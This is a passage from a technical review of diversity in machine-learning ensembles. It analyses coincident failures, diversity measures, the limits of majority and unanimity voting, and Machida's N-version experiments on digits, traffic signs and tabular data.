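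Guided by the correlations, the researchers selected three networks that used different sensor data and shared no errors on the 314 test examples. Their majority vote was also correct on all 100 examples in a second set. A trio that used only pressure data achieved the same results. One of its networks received the original readings, and the other two received readings transformed by additional networks, one of which had random, untrained weights. The individual accuracies in this trio were 99.3%, 98.1% and 95.7%.

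These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A network with 98.3% accuracy makes about five errors in 314 examples, so three independent networks would usually have no errors in common, and the researchers had picked the trios because they met this condition. The second test was too small to make up for this, since a single network with the same error rate would have about a 19% chance of getting all 100 examples right. The pressure-only trio also has a common cause of failure, because a defective pressure sensor would give all three networks bad input.

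Sharkey and Sharkey also proposed four levels of diversity, which describe how a set of variants fails on a given test set:

| Level | Coincident failures | Majority vote | Inputs that every variant gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Always right | None |
| 2 | Some | Always right | None |
| 3 | Some | Sometimes wrong | None |
| 4 | Some | Sometimes wrong | Some |

At Level 3, at least one variant is always right, so a better way of combining the outputs might still recover the correct answer. At Level 4, that is impossible for some inputs. The network, support vector machine and random forest that all misclassified the same 2 images of the digit 0 are at Level 4. A set of variants can also move down the scale as the test set grows, because further testing can reveal new coincident failures but can't remove old ones.

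### Networks and trees together

Partridge later worked with Wenjia Wang on ensembles that mixed neural networks and decision trees. In *Diversity between Neural Networks and Decision Trees for Building Multiple Classifier Systems*, Wang, Jones and Partridge (2000) trained both on a medical classification problem and reduced the input data to the most salient features, hoping to increase diversity further. The ensembles that combined networks and trees trained on the selected features were more diverse and classified better. Of the diversity measures tested, CFD appeared to be effective for ensembles that use majority voting.

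Wang, Partridge and Etherington (2001), in *Hybrid Ensembles and Coincident-Failure Diversity*, applied the approach to predicting which military recruits would be injured in training. They found that coincident-failure diversity was low among members of the same kind and relatively high between networks and trees. The mixed ensembles were considerably diverse, and the researchers attributed their better performance to this diversity. *Intelligent ensemble system aids osteoporosis early detection*, from the same group, reports a similar result for an ensemble of networks and trees that helps general practitioners assess a patient's risk of osteoporosis.

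These results fit Littlewood and Miller's theory, in which versions from two different methods can fail together less often than versions from one. They are also some evidence against the view that only the training data matter. But if the failures of networks can overlap as heavily as they did in the engine experiments, showing that those of a mixed ensemble overlap less is a modest result. It does not show that the failures of networks and trees are independent. In the medical study, the best ensembles also varied both technique and choice of features, so the improvement can't be attributed to technique alone.

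### Measuring the overlap between two variants

CFD is one of many measures of diversity. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten of them. Four of the ten start from a table that counts how often two variants are right and wrong together. Suppose that variants A and B each classify the same 100 inputs and are each right on 90:

| | B right | B wrong |
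|---|---|---|
| **A right** | a = 84 | b = 6 |
| **A wrong** | c = 6 | d = 4 |

If their failures were independent, they would both be wrong on only 1 input, and the four counts would be 81, 9, 9 and 1. The measures for both cases, with n for the total number of inputs, are:

| Measure | Formula | A and B | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q statistic | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Correlation | (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)) | 0.33 | 0 |
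| Disagreement | (b + c) / n | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Double fault | d / n | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CFD, for two variants | (b + c) / (b + c + d) | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The Q statistic and the correlation are positive if the variants tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which exactly one variant is right, and double fault is the share on which both fail. Measuring double fault always requires knowing the right answers. In a task with two classes, a developer can measure disagreement in operation without them, because whenever two variants differ, exactly one is right.

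Only the Q statistic and the correlation have a fixed value for independent variants. The other three measures also depend on the variants' accuracy. Two independent variants with 60% accuracy would both be right on 36 of 100 inputs, disagree on 48 and both be wrong on 16. Their CFD is 48/64, or 0.75, the same as for A and B, which fail together four times as often as they would if they were independent. A high CFD between networks and trees is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the error rates are also known.

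The Q statistic has a different weakness, which matters most for very reliable systems. It equals 1 whenever one variant's errors all lie within the other's, and −1 whenever the two never fail together. In Knight and Leveson's data, versions 3 and 24 never failed on the same input, so their Q is −1, the best possible value. But two independent versions would have had only 0.6 expected joint failures in a million inputs, and none more than half of the time. For versions 7 and 12, every failure of the first was also a failure of the second, so Q is 1, but the correlation is only 0.41 because version 12 failed on many other inputs. When errors are rare, the failure counts are more informative than Q or the correlation.

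### How much a majority vote can gain or lose

The accuracy of the individual variants does not determine the accuracy of their vote. Kuncheva, Whitaker and two colleagues had earlier worked out the limits on the vote's accuracy, which can be calculated for three classifiers with simple arithmetic.

Suppose each of three classifiers is right on 60 of 100 inputs. Together they give 180 right answers. A correct majority needs at least two right answers on the same input, so the vote can be right on at most 180/2 = 90 inputs. It reaches this limit if exactly two classifiers are right on each of 90 inputs and none is right on the other 10.

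The vote is least accurate when as many right answers as possible are wasted. This happens when some inputs have three right answers, one more than necessary, and all the others have one, which is too few to win. If x of the 100 inputs have three right answers, then 3x + (100 − x) = 180, so x = 40, and the majority is right on only those 40 inputs.

| Inputs, out of 100, on which | Best case | Independent failures | Worst case |
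|---|---|---|---|
| all three are right | 0 | 21.6 | 40 |
| exactly two are right | 90 | 43.2 | 0 |
| exactly one is right | 0 | 28.8 | 60 |
| none is right | 10 | 6.4 | 0 |
| **the majority is right** | **90** | **64.8** | **40** |

Three classifiers that are each right on 60 of 100 inputs can produce a majority vote that is right on as many as 90 or as few as 40. In the best case, each of the three pairs is right on a different 30 inputs while the third classifier is wrong. In the worst case, each classifier is the only one right on 20 inputs, and all three are right on the other 40. Three identical classifiers would be right together on 60 inputs, so the worst vote does not come from the classifiers with the greatest overlap. The Q statistic for every pair is −0.5 in the best case, 0.33 in the worst case and 1 for identical classifiers. As Q rises from −0.5 to 1, the accuracy of the vote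 can therefore fall from 90% to 40% and then recover to 60%.

The range narrows as the classifiers improve. For three classifiers with accuracy p of at least two thirds, the best possible vote is always right, and the worst has an accuracy of (3p − 1)/2. At 97%, the worst case is 95.5%, as in the earlier example where exactly two variants share every error.

The best pattern of errors for a majority vote can be the worst for a unanimity rule. In a task with two classes, the team in the best case for majority voting agrees only on the 10 inputs where all three members are wrong, so every output is a silent error. The team in the worst case for majority voting agrees only when it is right, so it outputs 40 correct answers, withholds 60 and never makes a silent error.

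### Ten measures and four experiments

Kuncheva and Whitaker wanted to know whether diversity measures could predict how much a team would gain from voting. Besides the five in the table, they tested five that describe a whole team. Several of the ten are closely related. For example, the Kohavi-Wolpert variance is the average disagreement multiplied by a constant. The measure called "difficulty" is the variance across inputs in the share of members that are right. It is the counterpart, for a team, of the variance of the difficulty function in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

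The first experiment used simulated right and wrong answers instead of real classifiers, for teams of three, five or nine members with accuracies of about 60% or 70%. Within each team, every pair of members overlapped to about the same degree. In these simple conditions, all ten diversity measures closely tracked the vote's gain over the best member, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the teams by diversity and by gain gave the same order.

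In the second experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 possible ways in which three classifiers could each be right on exactly 18 of 30 inputs. The pairs within a team could now overlap to different degrees, and the relationship between diversity and the accuracy of the vote became much weaker. The correlation was 0.74 for CFD and only about 0.5 for the other nine measures. In one team, the three pairs have Q values of 0.75, −0.72 and −0.50. Their average of −0.16 misleadingly suggests useful diversity. The vote is right on only 17 of the 30 inputs, one fewer than each member alone, because the heavily overlapping pair can outvote the third classifier when both are wrong. Two similar networks and a decision tree could easily form such a team. Very high diversity still guaranteed a gain, whatever the pattern of overlap.

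The third experiment used real data from 569 patients with benign or malignant breast masses. The researchers divided ten measurements of each patient's cells among three simple classifiers in every possible way and trained 14,700 teams. The correlations between diversity and the majority vote's gain over the best member ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value, too low to be useful for prediction. For double fault, the correlation even had the wrong sign, as teams whose members failed together more often tended to gain slightly more. This is probably because weaker members share more errors but also leave more room for improvement.

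For the fourth experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker built teams of nine classifiers for two more tasks, one with speech sounds and one with artificial data. In some teams, each member learned from a random sample of the training data, and in others the members had random decision boundaries. Diversity again correlated only weakly with accuracy, with averages between 0.08 and 0.30. Less accurate members also did not make a team more diverse, contrary to what many researchers expected.

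Double fault was a notable exception. For teams of neural networks on the speech sounds, its correlation with the accuracy of the majority vote was −0.95. This is less of a success for diversity measurement than it appears, because double fault is closely tied to the vote's own errors. For three variants, the relationship is exact:

P(majority wrong) = DF₁₂ + DF₁₃ + DF₂₃ − 2 × P(all three wrong)

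Here DF₁₂ is the double fault of variants 1 and 2, and a majority vote counts as wrong when at least two variants are wrong. The subtraction is necessary because an input on which all three variants fail is counted in every pair. A developer with enough data to calculate these numbers could just as well count how often the vote is wrong.

Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that developers are right to want diverse classifiers, but that it was unclear whether measuring diversity had any practical value in building them. As a single measure, they recommend the Q statistic, since it is easy to calculate and 0 means independence. They also pointed out that the gains in the breast cancer experiment were small and that a relationship might be clearer among teams that differ more in diversity. Each of their teams consisted of classifiers of one type, so the experiments do not rule out that adding a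 decision tree to a pair of networks changes the overlap enough to matter.

### Useful and harmful disagreement

For models whose outputs are averaged instead of counted as votes, there is a formula that connects overlap with accuracy. Tumer and Ghosh, whose result Kuncheva and Whitaker summarise, considered classifiers that estimate the probability of each class. Some error is unavoidable because the classes themselves overlap. If E is the additional error of a single classifier, L the number of classifiers and δ the correlation between their estimation errors, the additional error after averaging is

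E × (1 + δ(L − 1)) / L

Within the model, less correlation always means less error. With three classifiers, averaging removes two thirds of the additional error if δ is 0, one third if δ is 0.5, and none if δ is 1. However, the derivation makes assumptions that real classifiers violate. For example, it treats a classifier's estimates for different classes as independent, although they must add up to 1.

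A majority vote has no such simple relationship, and Kuncheva and Whitaker give an extreme example. Two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so the vote is always right. Replacing one of the perfect classifiers with a copy of the bad one makes the vote always wrong, but disagreement stays the same because two of the three pairs still differ on every input.

Later theory of ensembles resolves this by separating good diversity from bad diversity. In a task with two classes, this gives

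error of the vote = average error of the members − good diversity + bad diversity

where good diversity is the average share of members that the majority correctly outvotes, and bad diversity is the average share that it wrongly outvotes. For the three classifiers with 60% accuracy, the average error is 40%:

| | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 30 points | 0 points | 10% |
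| Independent failures | 14.4 points | 9.6 points | 35.2% |
| Worst case | 0 points | 20 points | 60% |

In the best case, a single wrong member is outvoted by the other two on 90% of inputs, which gives 30 points of good diversity. In the worst case, the only member with the right answer is outvoted on 60% of inputs, which gives 20 points of bad diversity. The gain from voting is good diversity minus bad diversity. For three members, average disagreement is exactly twice the sum of the two, and a measure that adds them can't reliably predict the gain.

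The same distinction applies to a decision tree added to two neural networks. If the networks usually make different mistakes, the tree can supply the second right vote when one of them fails. If the networks usually fail together, the tree's right answers count as bad diversity under a majority vote, however different its errors are from theirs, though those answers are still useful under a unanimity rule.

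## A neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest on digits and traffic signs

Partridge and Wang combined neural networks with decision trees but did not include support vector machines. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019), Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba tested all three techniques by training a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest on the same images and comparing their errors. He published enough figures to work out how often each pair failed together, and so to check how well different voting rules would have worked.

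### Three models and two measures

The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixel images, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A second test used photographs of 62 kinds of Belgian traffic sign, scaled to 32 × 32 pixels, with 4,591 for training and 2,520 for testing.

The neural network was a small convolutional network, which slides filters over an image to detect local patterns such as edges. It had one layer of filters and went through the training images ten times. For the random forest, Machida tried many combinations of settings and kept the best. He fixed the support vector machine's two main settings in advance and gave it digitised pixel values instead of the original shades of grey.

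Machida defined two measures of how the error sets overlap. If S is the set of test inputs and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the error sets of the three variants, then

Cov = 1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃| / |S|

Cer = 1 − |E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ E₃| / |S|

The vertical bars mean "number of inputs in". Cov, the coverage of errors, is the share of inputs that at least one variant gets right. No way of choosing among the variants' answers can be right more often than that. Cer, the certainty of accurate prediction, is the share that all the variants get right. For a single variant, both measures equal its accuracy. (*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) extends them to systems that locate several objects in one image.)

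Adding a variant can never lower Cov or raise Cer, so a higher Cov alone is not much of an achievement. Even a variant that guessed at random would classify correctly about a tenth of the digits the network gets wrong, which would raise Cov slightly.

### How the errors on the digits overlapped

The network misclassified 109 of the 10,000 digits, the forest 293 and the support vector machine 296. For the three together, Cov was 0.9934, so all three were wrong on 66 images, and Cer was 0.9561, so at least one was wrong on 439.

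The other counts follow by arithmetic. Machida gives a Cov of 0.9918 for the network with the forest and 0.9927 for the network with the support vector machine, which means 82 and 73 coincident failures. If x is the number for the forest with the support vector machine, then

439 = 109 + 293 + 296 − 82 − 73 − x + 66

and x is 170. The table compares these counts with the numbers expected if the variants failed independently:

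| Variants wrong on the same image | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Network and forest | 3.2 | 82 |
| Network and support vector machine | 3.2 | 73 |
| Forest and support vector machine | 8.7 | 170 |
| All three | 0.1 | 66 |

The forest was wrong on 2.9% of all images, but on 75% of those that the network misread. For the support vector machine, the figures were 3.0% and 67%. The errors overlapped this much even though the techniques draw their boundaries in quite different ways. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some inputs are much harder than others.

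### Why the majority vote did worse than the network

The same counts divide the 10,000 images into eight groups, according to which variants were wrong:

| Wrong variants | Images | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,561 | Right |
| Network only | 20 | Right |
| Forest only | 107 | Right |
| Support vector machine only | 119 | Right |
| Network and forest | 16 | Wrong |
| Network and support vector machine | 7 | Wrong |
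| Forest and support vector machine | 104 | Wrong |
| All three | 66 | Wrong |

The majority vote was wrong on 193 images, an accuracy of 98.07%, compared with 98.91% for the network alone. Voting corrected 20 of the network's errors, but on 104 other images the two weaker variants outvoted the network when it was right.

Machida derived a general condition from this. Let variant 1 be the most accurate. The vote does better than variant 1 on inputs where only variant 1 is wrong, and worse on inputs where variants 2 and 3 are both wrong but variant 1 is right. On all other inputs, the two do equally well. A majority vote therefore beats the best variant if

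(inputs where only variant 1 is wrong) > (inputs where only variants 2 and 3 are wrong)

Here the numbers are 20 and 104. Machida calls this a necessary condition, but the derivation shows that it is also sufficient. It follows that the vote can beat the best variant only if the two weaker variants share fewer errors than the best variant makes in total. In this experiment they shared 170 errors and the network made only 109, so voting would have done worse than the network no matter which images the network had misread.

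The weaker variants did harm partly because they were less accurate and partly because they were often wrong on the same images. If the three variants had kept their error rates but failed independently, the majority would have been wrong on only about 15 images.

The results for individual digits support this explanation. Machida writes that the network made the fewest errors on every digit, but his figures show that the forest did best on the digit 6, with 19 errors against 22 for the network and 25 for the support vector machine. This is also the only digit on which the majority vote beat the best variant, with 16 errors. On the digit 3, the network made 3 errors, the others made 34 and 27, and the vote made 14. The vote's advantage on the digit 6 is only three images and could be due to chance, but it appeared where the techniques were most evenly matched.

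Two standard reliability formulas give inaccurate predictions here. The formula for independent variants predicts an accuracy of 99.85%, which is too high. An older formula for dependent software versions predicts 97.38%, which is too low and amounts to about 262 errors instead of 193. This second formula assumes that all versions are equally reliable and that every pair overlaps to the same degree. Machida set that overlap to the value for the network and the forest, the highest of the three pairs.

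Redundancy effectiveness, the measure from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, is about 18% for these variants. The average variant made 233 errors. Voting removed 40 of them, but would have removed 218 if the variants had failed independently. The figure is positive even though the vote did worse than the neural network alone, because the measure compares the vote with the average variant.

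The comparison with the average matters when nobody knows in advance which variant will be best. Machida suggests a vote for such cases, for example when a developer uses common models in a new environment. In his experiment, the vote was more accurate than two of the three variants and made fewer than twice as many errors as the best one. A developer with good test data from the new environment needs this protection less.

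The count of 193 may overstate the vote's silent errors because it includes every image on which at least two variants were wrong, even if their answers differed. Mark Joseph disputed the same counting rule in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The published figures do not include the wrong answers, so it is impossible to tell from them how many of the 193 errors a voter would have noticed.

Giving the network's vote more weight helps little when each variant outputs only a single digit. If the network's weight exceeds that of the other two combined, the system always follows the network. Otherwise, the other two can still outvote it whenever they agree. Weights can do more when the variants also output confidence scores, as in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. Machida thought that weighted voting probably explained the improvement found in an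 earlier study of three steering networks.

### Withholding an answer when the variants disagree

Machida recommends using different variants mainly to detect errors, so that the system can discard the result or alert another component when they disagree.

Under a unanimity rule, the three variants give the right answer on 9,561 images. They make a silent error only if all three name the same wrong digit, which can happen on at most 66 images, compared with 109 silent errors for the network alone. The system withholds its answer on at least 373 images (3.7%), and on a few more if the variants gave different wrong answers on some of the 66.

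The network was wrong on 43 of the 373 images and right on 330. For each error it catches, the system therefore discards nearly eight correct answers. Whether this is acceptable depends on the fallback.

The third variant, the random forest, added very little. With the network and the support vector machine alone, a unanimity rule leaves at most 73 silent errors and withholds 223 right answers. Adding the forest catches only 7 more of the network's errors and withholds another 107 right answers.

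Machida did not compare this rule with the simpler one of withholding the network's least confident answers, which needs no second model. Confidence can be badly misleading on inputs far from the training data, but that is probably less of a problem here because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. A developer should check whether the extra variants catch errors that a confidence threshold would miss.

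### Traffic signs

The photographs of signs were harder to classify, and the errors again overlapped heavily. The network was wrong on 130 of the 2,520 images, the support vector machine on 294 and the forest on 373. All three were wrong on 86 images. If they had failed independently, the same arithmetic as before gives about 2.

The majority vote was wrong on 230 images, 100 more than the network. Voting corrected 9 of the network's errors and introduced 109 new ones. A unanimity rule would leave at most 86 silent errors, but it would withhold at least 395 answers, almost 16% of the total. The network was right on 351 of those.

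Some signs are much more dangerous to misread than others, so Machida reported the results for stop signs separately. Of the 45 stop signs in the test set, the network misclassified 3, the support vector machine 9 and the forest 11. The majority vote was wrong on 6, twice as many as the network. The forest was wrong on all 3 signs that the network missed, while the support vector machine got 2 of them right. With a unanimity rule, at most one error would go unnoticed, but the system would withhold its answer on 15 of the 45 signs.

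Designers must decide separately what a vehicle should do on those 15. It could stop whenever any variant reports a stop sign, which would cover 44 of the 45 signs. But it would then also stop whenever any variant mistook another sign for a stop sign, and Machida's figures do not include how often that happened. Total error coverage is not enough to make this decision, because it counts a missed stop sign and a misread parking sign equally.

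### Different networks instead of different techniques

Machida also combined the original network with two others that he trained on the same images. One, Dense, had no filters and connected every pixel to every unit in its first layer. The other, Expand, had a second layer of filters and an extra ordinary layer. On the digits, Dense made 155 errors and Expand made 89.

Cov was 0.9971 and Cer was 0.9766, both higher than for the three techniques. All three networks were wrong on only 29 images. The majority vote was wrong on 90 images, one more than Expand alone, because it corrected 26 of Expand's errors and added 27.

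On traffic signs, the three networks' majority vote was wrong on 149 images, and the original network was wrong on 130. The vote was still worse than the best variant, but much better than the 230 errors of the three techniques. All three networks were wrong on 64 images.

The stop signs again show how a vote can discard useful information. Dense was the weakest of the three networks overall, with 247 errors on the signs, yet it recognised every stop sign. The original network missed 3 and Expand missed 4. They both missed 2 of the same signs, so the majority was wrong there even though Dense was right. Under a unanimity rule, the networks would have made no silent errors on stop signs and withheld an answer on 5.

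The support vector machine and the forest were weaker checks on the original network than Expand and Dense because they were less accurate, and there is little sign that their errors were less related to the network's. When the original network misread a digit, Expand was also wrong 42% of the time and Dense 51%, compared with 67% for the support vector machine and 75% for the forest. The correlation between error sets, one of Kuncheva and Whitaker's measures, was about the same for all four, at 0.46 with Expand, 0.42 with Dense, 0.45 with the forest and 0.40 with the support vector machine. The last two values somewhat understate how related the errors were, because when one variant makes nearly three times as many errors as another, their correlation can't get much above 0.6, even if they share every error the better one makes.

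The support vector machine was right on 36 of the digits that the network misread, more than three times as many as random guessing would be expected to get right, so these results do not prove that technique diversity is useless. But its 223 additional errors would have caused many false alarms. A second variant has to be right on the images that the first one gets wrong and on nearly all the others. Otherwise, most of its disagreements will be false alarms.

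### One network with altered images

Machida's last comparison used only one model. He ran the original network on each test image and on three altered copies: one shifted two pixels to the left, one rotated by 20 degrees and one with random noise added. If the network misclassifies an image near the border between two digits, it may classify a slightly altered copy correctly. The Laboratory for System Dependability describes this approach as considerably cheaper than building and running several models, and developers can add it to a system already in use.

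On the digits, the network made 128 errors on noisy copies, 393 on shifted copies and 691 on rotated copies. It misclassified only 43 images in all four forms, so Cov was 0.9957, higher than for the three techniques. But Cer fell to 0.9027, because the network often misclassified altered copies of digits it had classified correctly in their original form.

The following table applies the unanimity rule to each combination that Machida tested on the digits. Every row includes the original network, which makes 109 silent errors by itself:

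| Original network combined with | Silent errors (at most) | Network errors caught (at least) | Right network answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 82 | 27 | 211 |
| Support vector machine | 73 | 36 | 223 |
| Forest and support vector machine | 66 | 43 | 330 |
| Dense | 56 | 53 | 99 |
| Expand | 46 | 63 | 43 |
| Dense and Expand | 29 | 80 | 125 |
| Noisy copy | 93 | 16 | 35 |
| Shifted copy | 70 | 39 | 323 |
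| Rotated copy | 76 | 33 | 615 |
| All three altered copies | 43 | 66 | 864 |

Expand alone was a better check than the forest and support vector machine together. It caught at least 63 of the network's errors, and the system withheld only 43 right answers. The noisy copy caused few false alarms but caught few errors, not many more than the 11 or so that random guessing would catch.

Altered copies did much worse on traffic signs. The network misclassified all four forms of an image in 87 cases, about as many as all three techniques misclassified together, but requiring the four answers to agree would withhold at least 774 answers out of 2,520. The copies did not help with stop signs. The network missed the same 3 signs in every form, and the system would have withheld its answer on 29 of the other 42. Machida advises against the method in such a case, though he recommends trying it before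 building additional models because it takes little effort.

A companion paper gives simple formulas for both approaches. Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019), measures the overlap between two models as

α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / min(|E₁|, |E₂|)

This is the share of the better model's errors that the other model also makes. If the better model has an error rate of f, both models are wrong on α × f of inputs. For the network and the forest, α is 82/109, or 0.75, and f is 1.09%, so both fail on 0.82% of images.

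For one model that receives two versions of an input, x₁ and x₂, the corresponding measure is

β = P(the model is wrong on x₂, given that it is wrong on x₁)

and the model is wrong on both versions with probability β × f. In the digit experiment, β was 0.64 for shifted copies, 0.70 for rotated ones and 0.85 for noisy ones. Lower values of α and β mean more diversity. Both formulas count the system as failing only if both outputs are wrong, so they assume that it can deal safely with a disagreement.

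A system can also use both kinds of diversity by giving each model a different input, such as the picture from its own camera. Suppose each of two models errs on 20% of inputs, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4. Two models with the same input then fail together on 10% of inputs, and one model with two inputs fails on both 8% of the time. Two models with different inputs fail together about 5.5% of the time. The 5.5% figure also assumes that an error on the first input does not change how strongly the two models' errors overlap on the second.

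According to a University of Tsukuba summary of Machida's 2023 follow-up, combining both kinds of diversity was the most stable choice under generally assumed conditions. This result is theoretical, and the best arrangement for a real system depends on the measured overlaps. Machida's 2025 talk, *High-Availability Machine Learning Systems*, presents results for six pairings of two networks with original or noisy digits. The system answered only if both outputs agreed. The probability of avoiding a wrong output ranged from 0.9916 to 0.9967, which means about 84 errors per 10,000 images for the worst pairing and about 33 for the best.

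### How far the results apply

Machida's experiment used small images from old, widely used collections, and the test images closely resembled the training images. He did not test fog, damaged cameras or unfamiliar signs, where the techniques' different behaviour far from the training data might matter more. He also reports only one trained model of each kind. Retraining the network from different random starting weights would change some of its errors, so small differences such as 90 errors against 89 are not meaningful.

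The accuracy gap may partly reflect the settings. Machida searched for good settings only for the forest, because he aimed to compare error sets, not to build the best classifiers. A better-tuned support vector machine might have come closer to the network's accuracy and done less harm in the vote, but a stronger network would have widened the gap again. For images, where neural networks have a large advantage, a developer can't count on finding a support vector machine or forest that is nearly as accurate.

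The same group later replaced the older techniques with newer networks. *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems* (Afrin and Machida, 2024) combined two convolutional networks with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The system took a majority vote and dropped the image if all three answers differed. The researchers tested it on two sets of 10,000 small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100.

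With 10 classes, the best vote scored 0.9867 and the transformer alone 0.9869. With 100 classes, the vote scored 0.9336 and the transformer 0.9175. The vote's scores evidently leave out the dropped images. An otherwise identical system that used the transformer's answer for those images scored 0.9165 with 100 classes. If the vote's score had counted the dropped images as failures, using the transformer's answers for them could not have lowered it.

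Converted into numbers of images, the results are:

| | Right | Wrong | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, transformer alone | 9,869 | 131 | 0 |
| 10 classes, majority vote | 9,837 | 133 | 30 |
| 100 classes, transformer alone | 9,175 | 825 | 0 |
| 100 classes, majority vote | 8,975 | 638 | 387 |

With 10 classes, the vote was slightly worse than the transformer in every respect. With 100 classes, it prevented 187 silent errors but gave 200 fewer right answers than the transformer. Two differences between the tests probably contributed to the different results. The two convolutional networks made more than twice as many errors as the transformer with 10 classes, but only about 1.5 and 2.1 times as many with 100. With more classes, the variants also have more ways to be wrong, so they are less likely to give the same wrong answer.

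Afrin and Machida also shortened the response time by running the two faster convolutional networks first and calling the transformer only if they disagreed. If the first two agree, they already form a majority, so the results were the same as with a full vote, but the average response time with 10 classes fell from 21 to 13 milliseconds. This time saving does not apply to a unanimity rule, which needs the third variant's answer whenever the first two agree.

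## Sensor readings and system logs: where the techniques are closer in accuracy

Many safety systems work with tables instead of images. A monitoring program might record a machine's temperature, pressure and vibration every second, or a server's memory use and network traffic, with one row per moment and one column per measurement. On such data, tree-based models often match or beat neural networks. Tables are therefore a fairer test of the strategy than digits and traffic signs, where two weak variants outvoted a much better network.

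Majority voting helps more when the variants are equally accurate. Suppose three variants each misclassify 100 of 10,000 inputs, and their errors overlap about as heavily as in Machida's digit experiment. Each pair shares 70 errors, including 60 common to all three. The majority is then wrong on those 60 inputs and on 10 more for each pair, or 90 in total, compared with 100 for each variant alone.

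An improvement from 100 errors to 90 is modest, but equal accuracy helps a unanimity rule more. In the same example, the system makes at most 60 silent errors and withholds its answer on at least 90 inputs. Any one variant is wrong on 40 of those 90 inputs and right on 50, so the system discards 1.25 right answers for each error it catches, compared with nearly eight in the digit experiment.

### Why trees and networks differ on tables

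*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets. On medium-sized tables of about 10,000 examples, tree-based models were still ahead after 20,000 hours of computing spent searching for good settings. To explain the gap, the researchers identified three properties of tables that cause neural networks difficulty: irrelevant columns, columns that are meaningful individually, and irregular relationships between the columns and the answer.

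A log of machine faults may contain columns unrelated to the faults, such as a serial number. A decision tree splits on one column at a time, so it can leave out irrelevant ones. An ordinary neural network feeds every column into its weighted sums and has to learn which ones to ignore. Irrelevant columns are a bigger problem for a support vector machine with a radial kernel, because the kernel depends on the distance between two rows and every column contributes to that distance. If 8 of 10 equally scaled columns are irrelevant, they account for about 80% of the squared distance between two random rows.

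Trees also benefit when each column has its own meaning. A tree can express a rule such as "temperature above 90°C" with one question, but it would need a long series of questions if someone replaced temperature and pressure with two mixtures of them. A support vector machine's results would not change if the mixing were a rotation, because rotation preserves distances, and an ordinary network's results would barely change. Neither technique can therefore take advantage of the original columns as a tree does.

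Irregular relationships include abrupt thresholds. For example, a pump may be safe at any pressure up to 8 bar and unsafe above it. A decision tree can place a sharp boundary at 8 bar, while neural networks and support vector machines tend to smooth the jump and make errors near it.

These differences are a better reason to expect separate errors than the fact that the techniques draw different boundaries. They also suggest that a network and a support vector machine are more like each other than either is like a tree. Both have similar weaknesses with irrelevant columns, mixed columns and sharp thresholds, so they may fail together where the tree is right and outvote it. Whether this happens depends on the data.

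### Ensembles across model families

Newer networks have since closed much of the gap. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, introduced a benchmark that its maintainers update as new models appear. They selected 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates and tested 16 kinds of model, including random forests, several types of neural network and gradient-boosted trees. (Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.)

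When the researchers tuned each model in the conventional way, a boosted-tree model called CatBoost came first. When they combined many configurations of each model, the top three were TabM and RealMLP, which are neural networks, and LightGBM, another boosted-tree model. On small datasets, TabPFNv2, a neural network pretrained for tabular problems in general, performed best.

An ensemble that drew on all the models outperformed each individual model and AutoGluon, an established program that builds ensembles automatically. Erickson and colleagues conclude that trees and networks both contribute to ensembles that strongly outperform either family alone, and that the long debate over which is better therefore presents a false choice.

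This is good evidence that mixing families can improve average performance, but the benchmark's main measure is the Elo rating, which reflects how often one model beats another rather than how many errors it avoids. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. A model that wins narrowly on most datasets can therefore have the same rating as one that wins by a wide margin.

The measures behind the ratings do not show coincident failures either. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for state-of-the-art claims, evaluates the benchmark's three types of task separately instead of using the combined rating. It measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones on the 30 datasets with two classes, the probability the model gave to the right class on the 8 with more classes, and the size of the errors on the 13 with numerical answers. All three measures are averages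 over a dataset, so a forest and a network could each keep the same score whether they failed on the same rows or on different ones.

The first version of TabArena also leaves out data whose conditions change over time, because it covers only tables in which a random split into training and test examples is appropriate. Readings from a sensor that slowly loses its calibration would not meet this condition, and they could cause errors in every variant that uses them.

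### Detecting intrusions and faults

Results closer to safety engineering are less favourable to mixed ensembles. In *Anomaly-based error and intrusion detection in tabular data*, Zoppi, Gazzini and Ceccarelli (2024) tested models on 23 datasets of network traffic, hard-disk records and readings from industrial equipment. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions no better than chance. Unlike accuracy, it is low for a model that labels everything normal when anomalies are rare.

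Random forests averaged 0.861 and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, averaged 0.860. The best network designed for tables, FastAI, averaged 0.698. The best network overall reached 0.735, after the researchers converted each table row into a small picture. The gap varied greatly between datasets. On one collection of network attacks, the forest scored 0.899 and FastAI 0.896, but on another the forest scored 0.868 and FastAI 0.517. On a third, training failed for every network, and they all scored 0.

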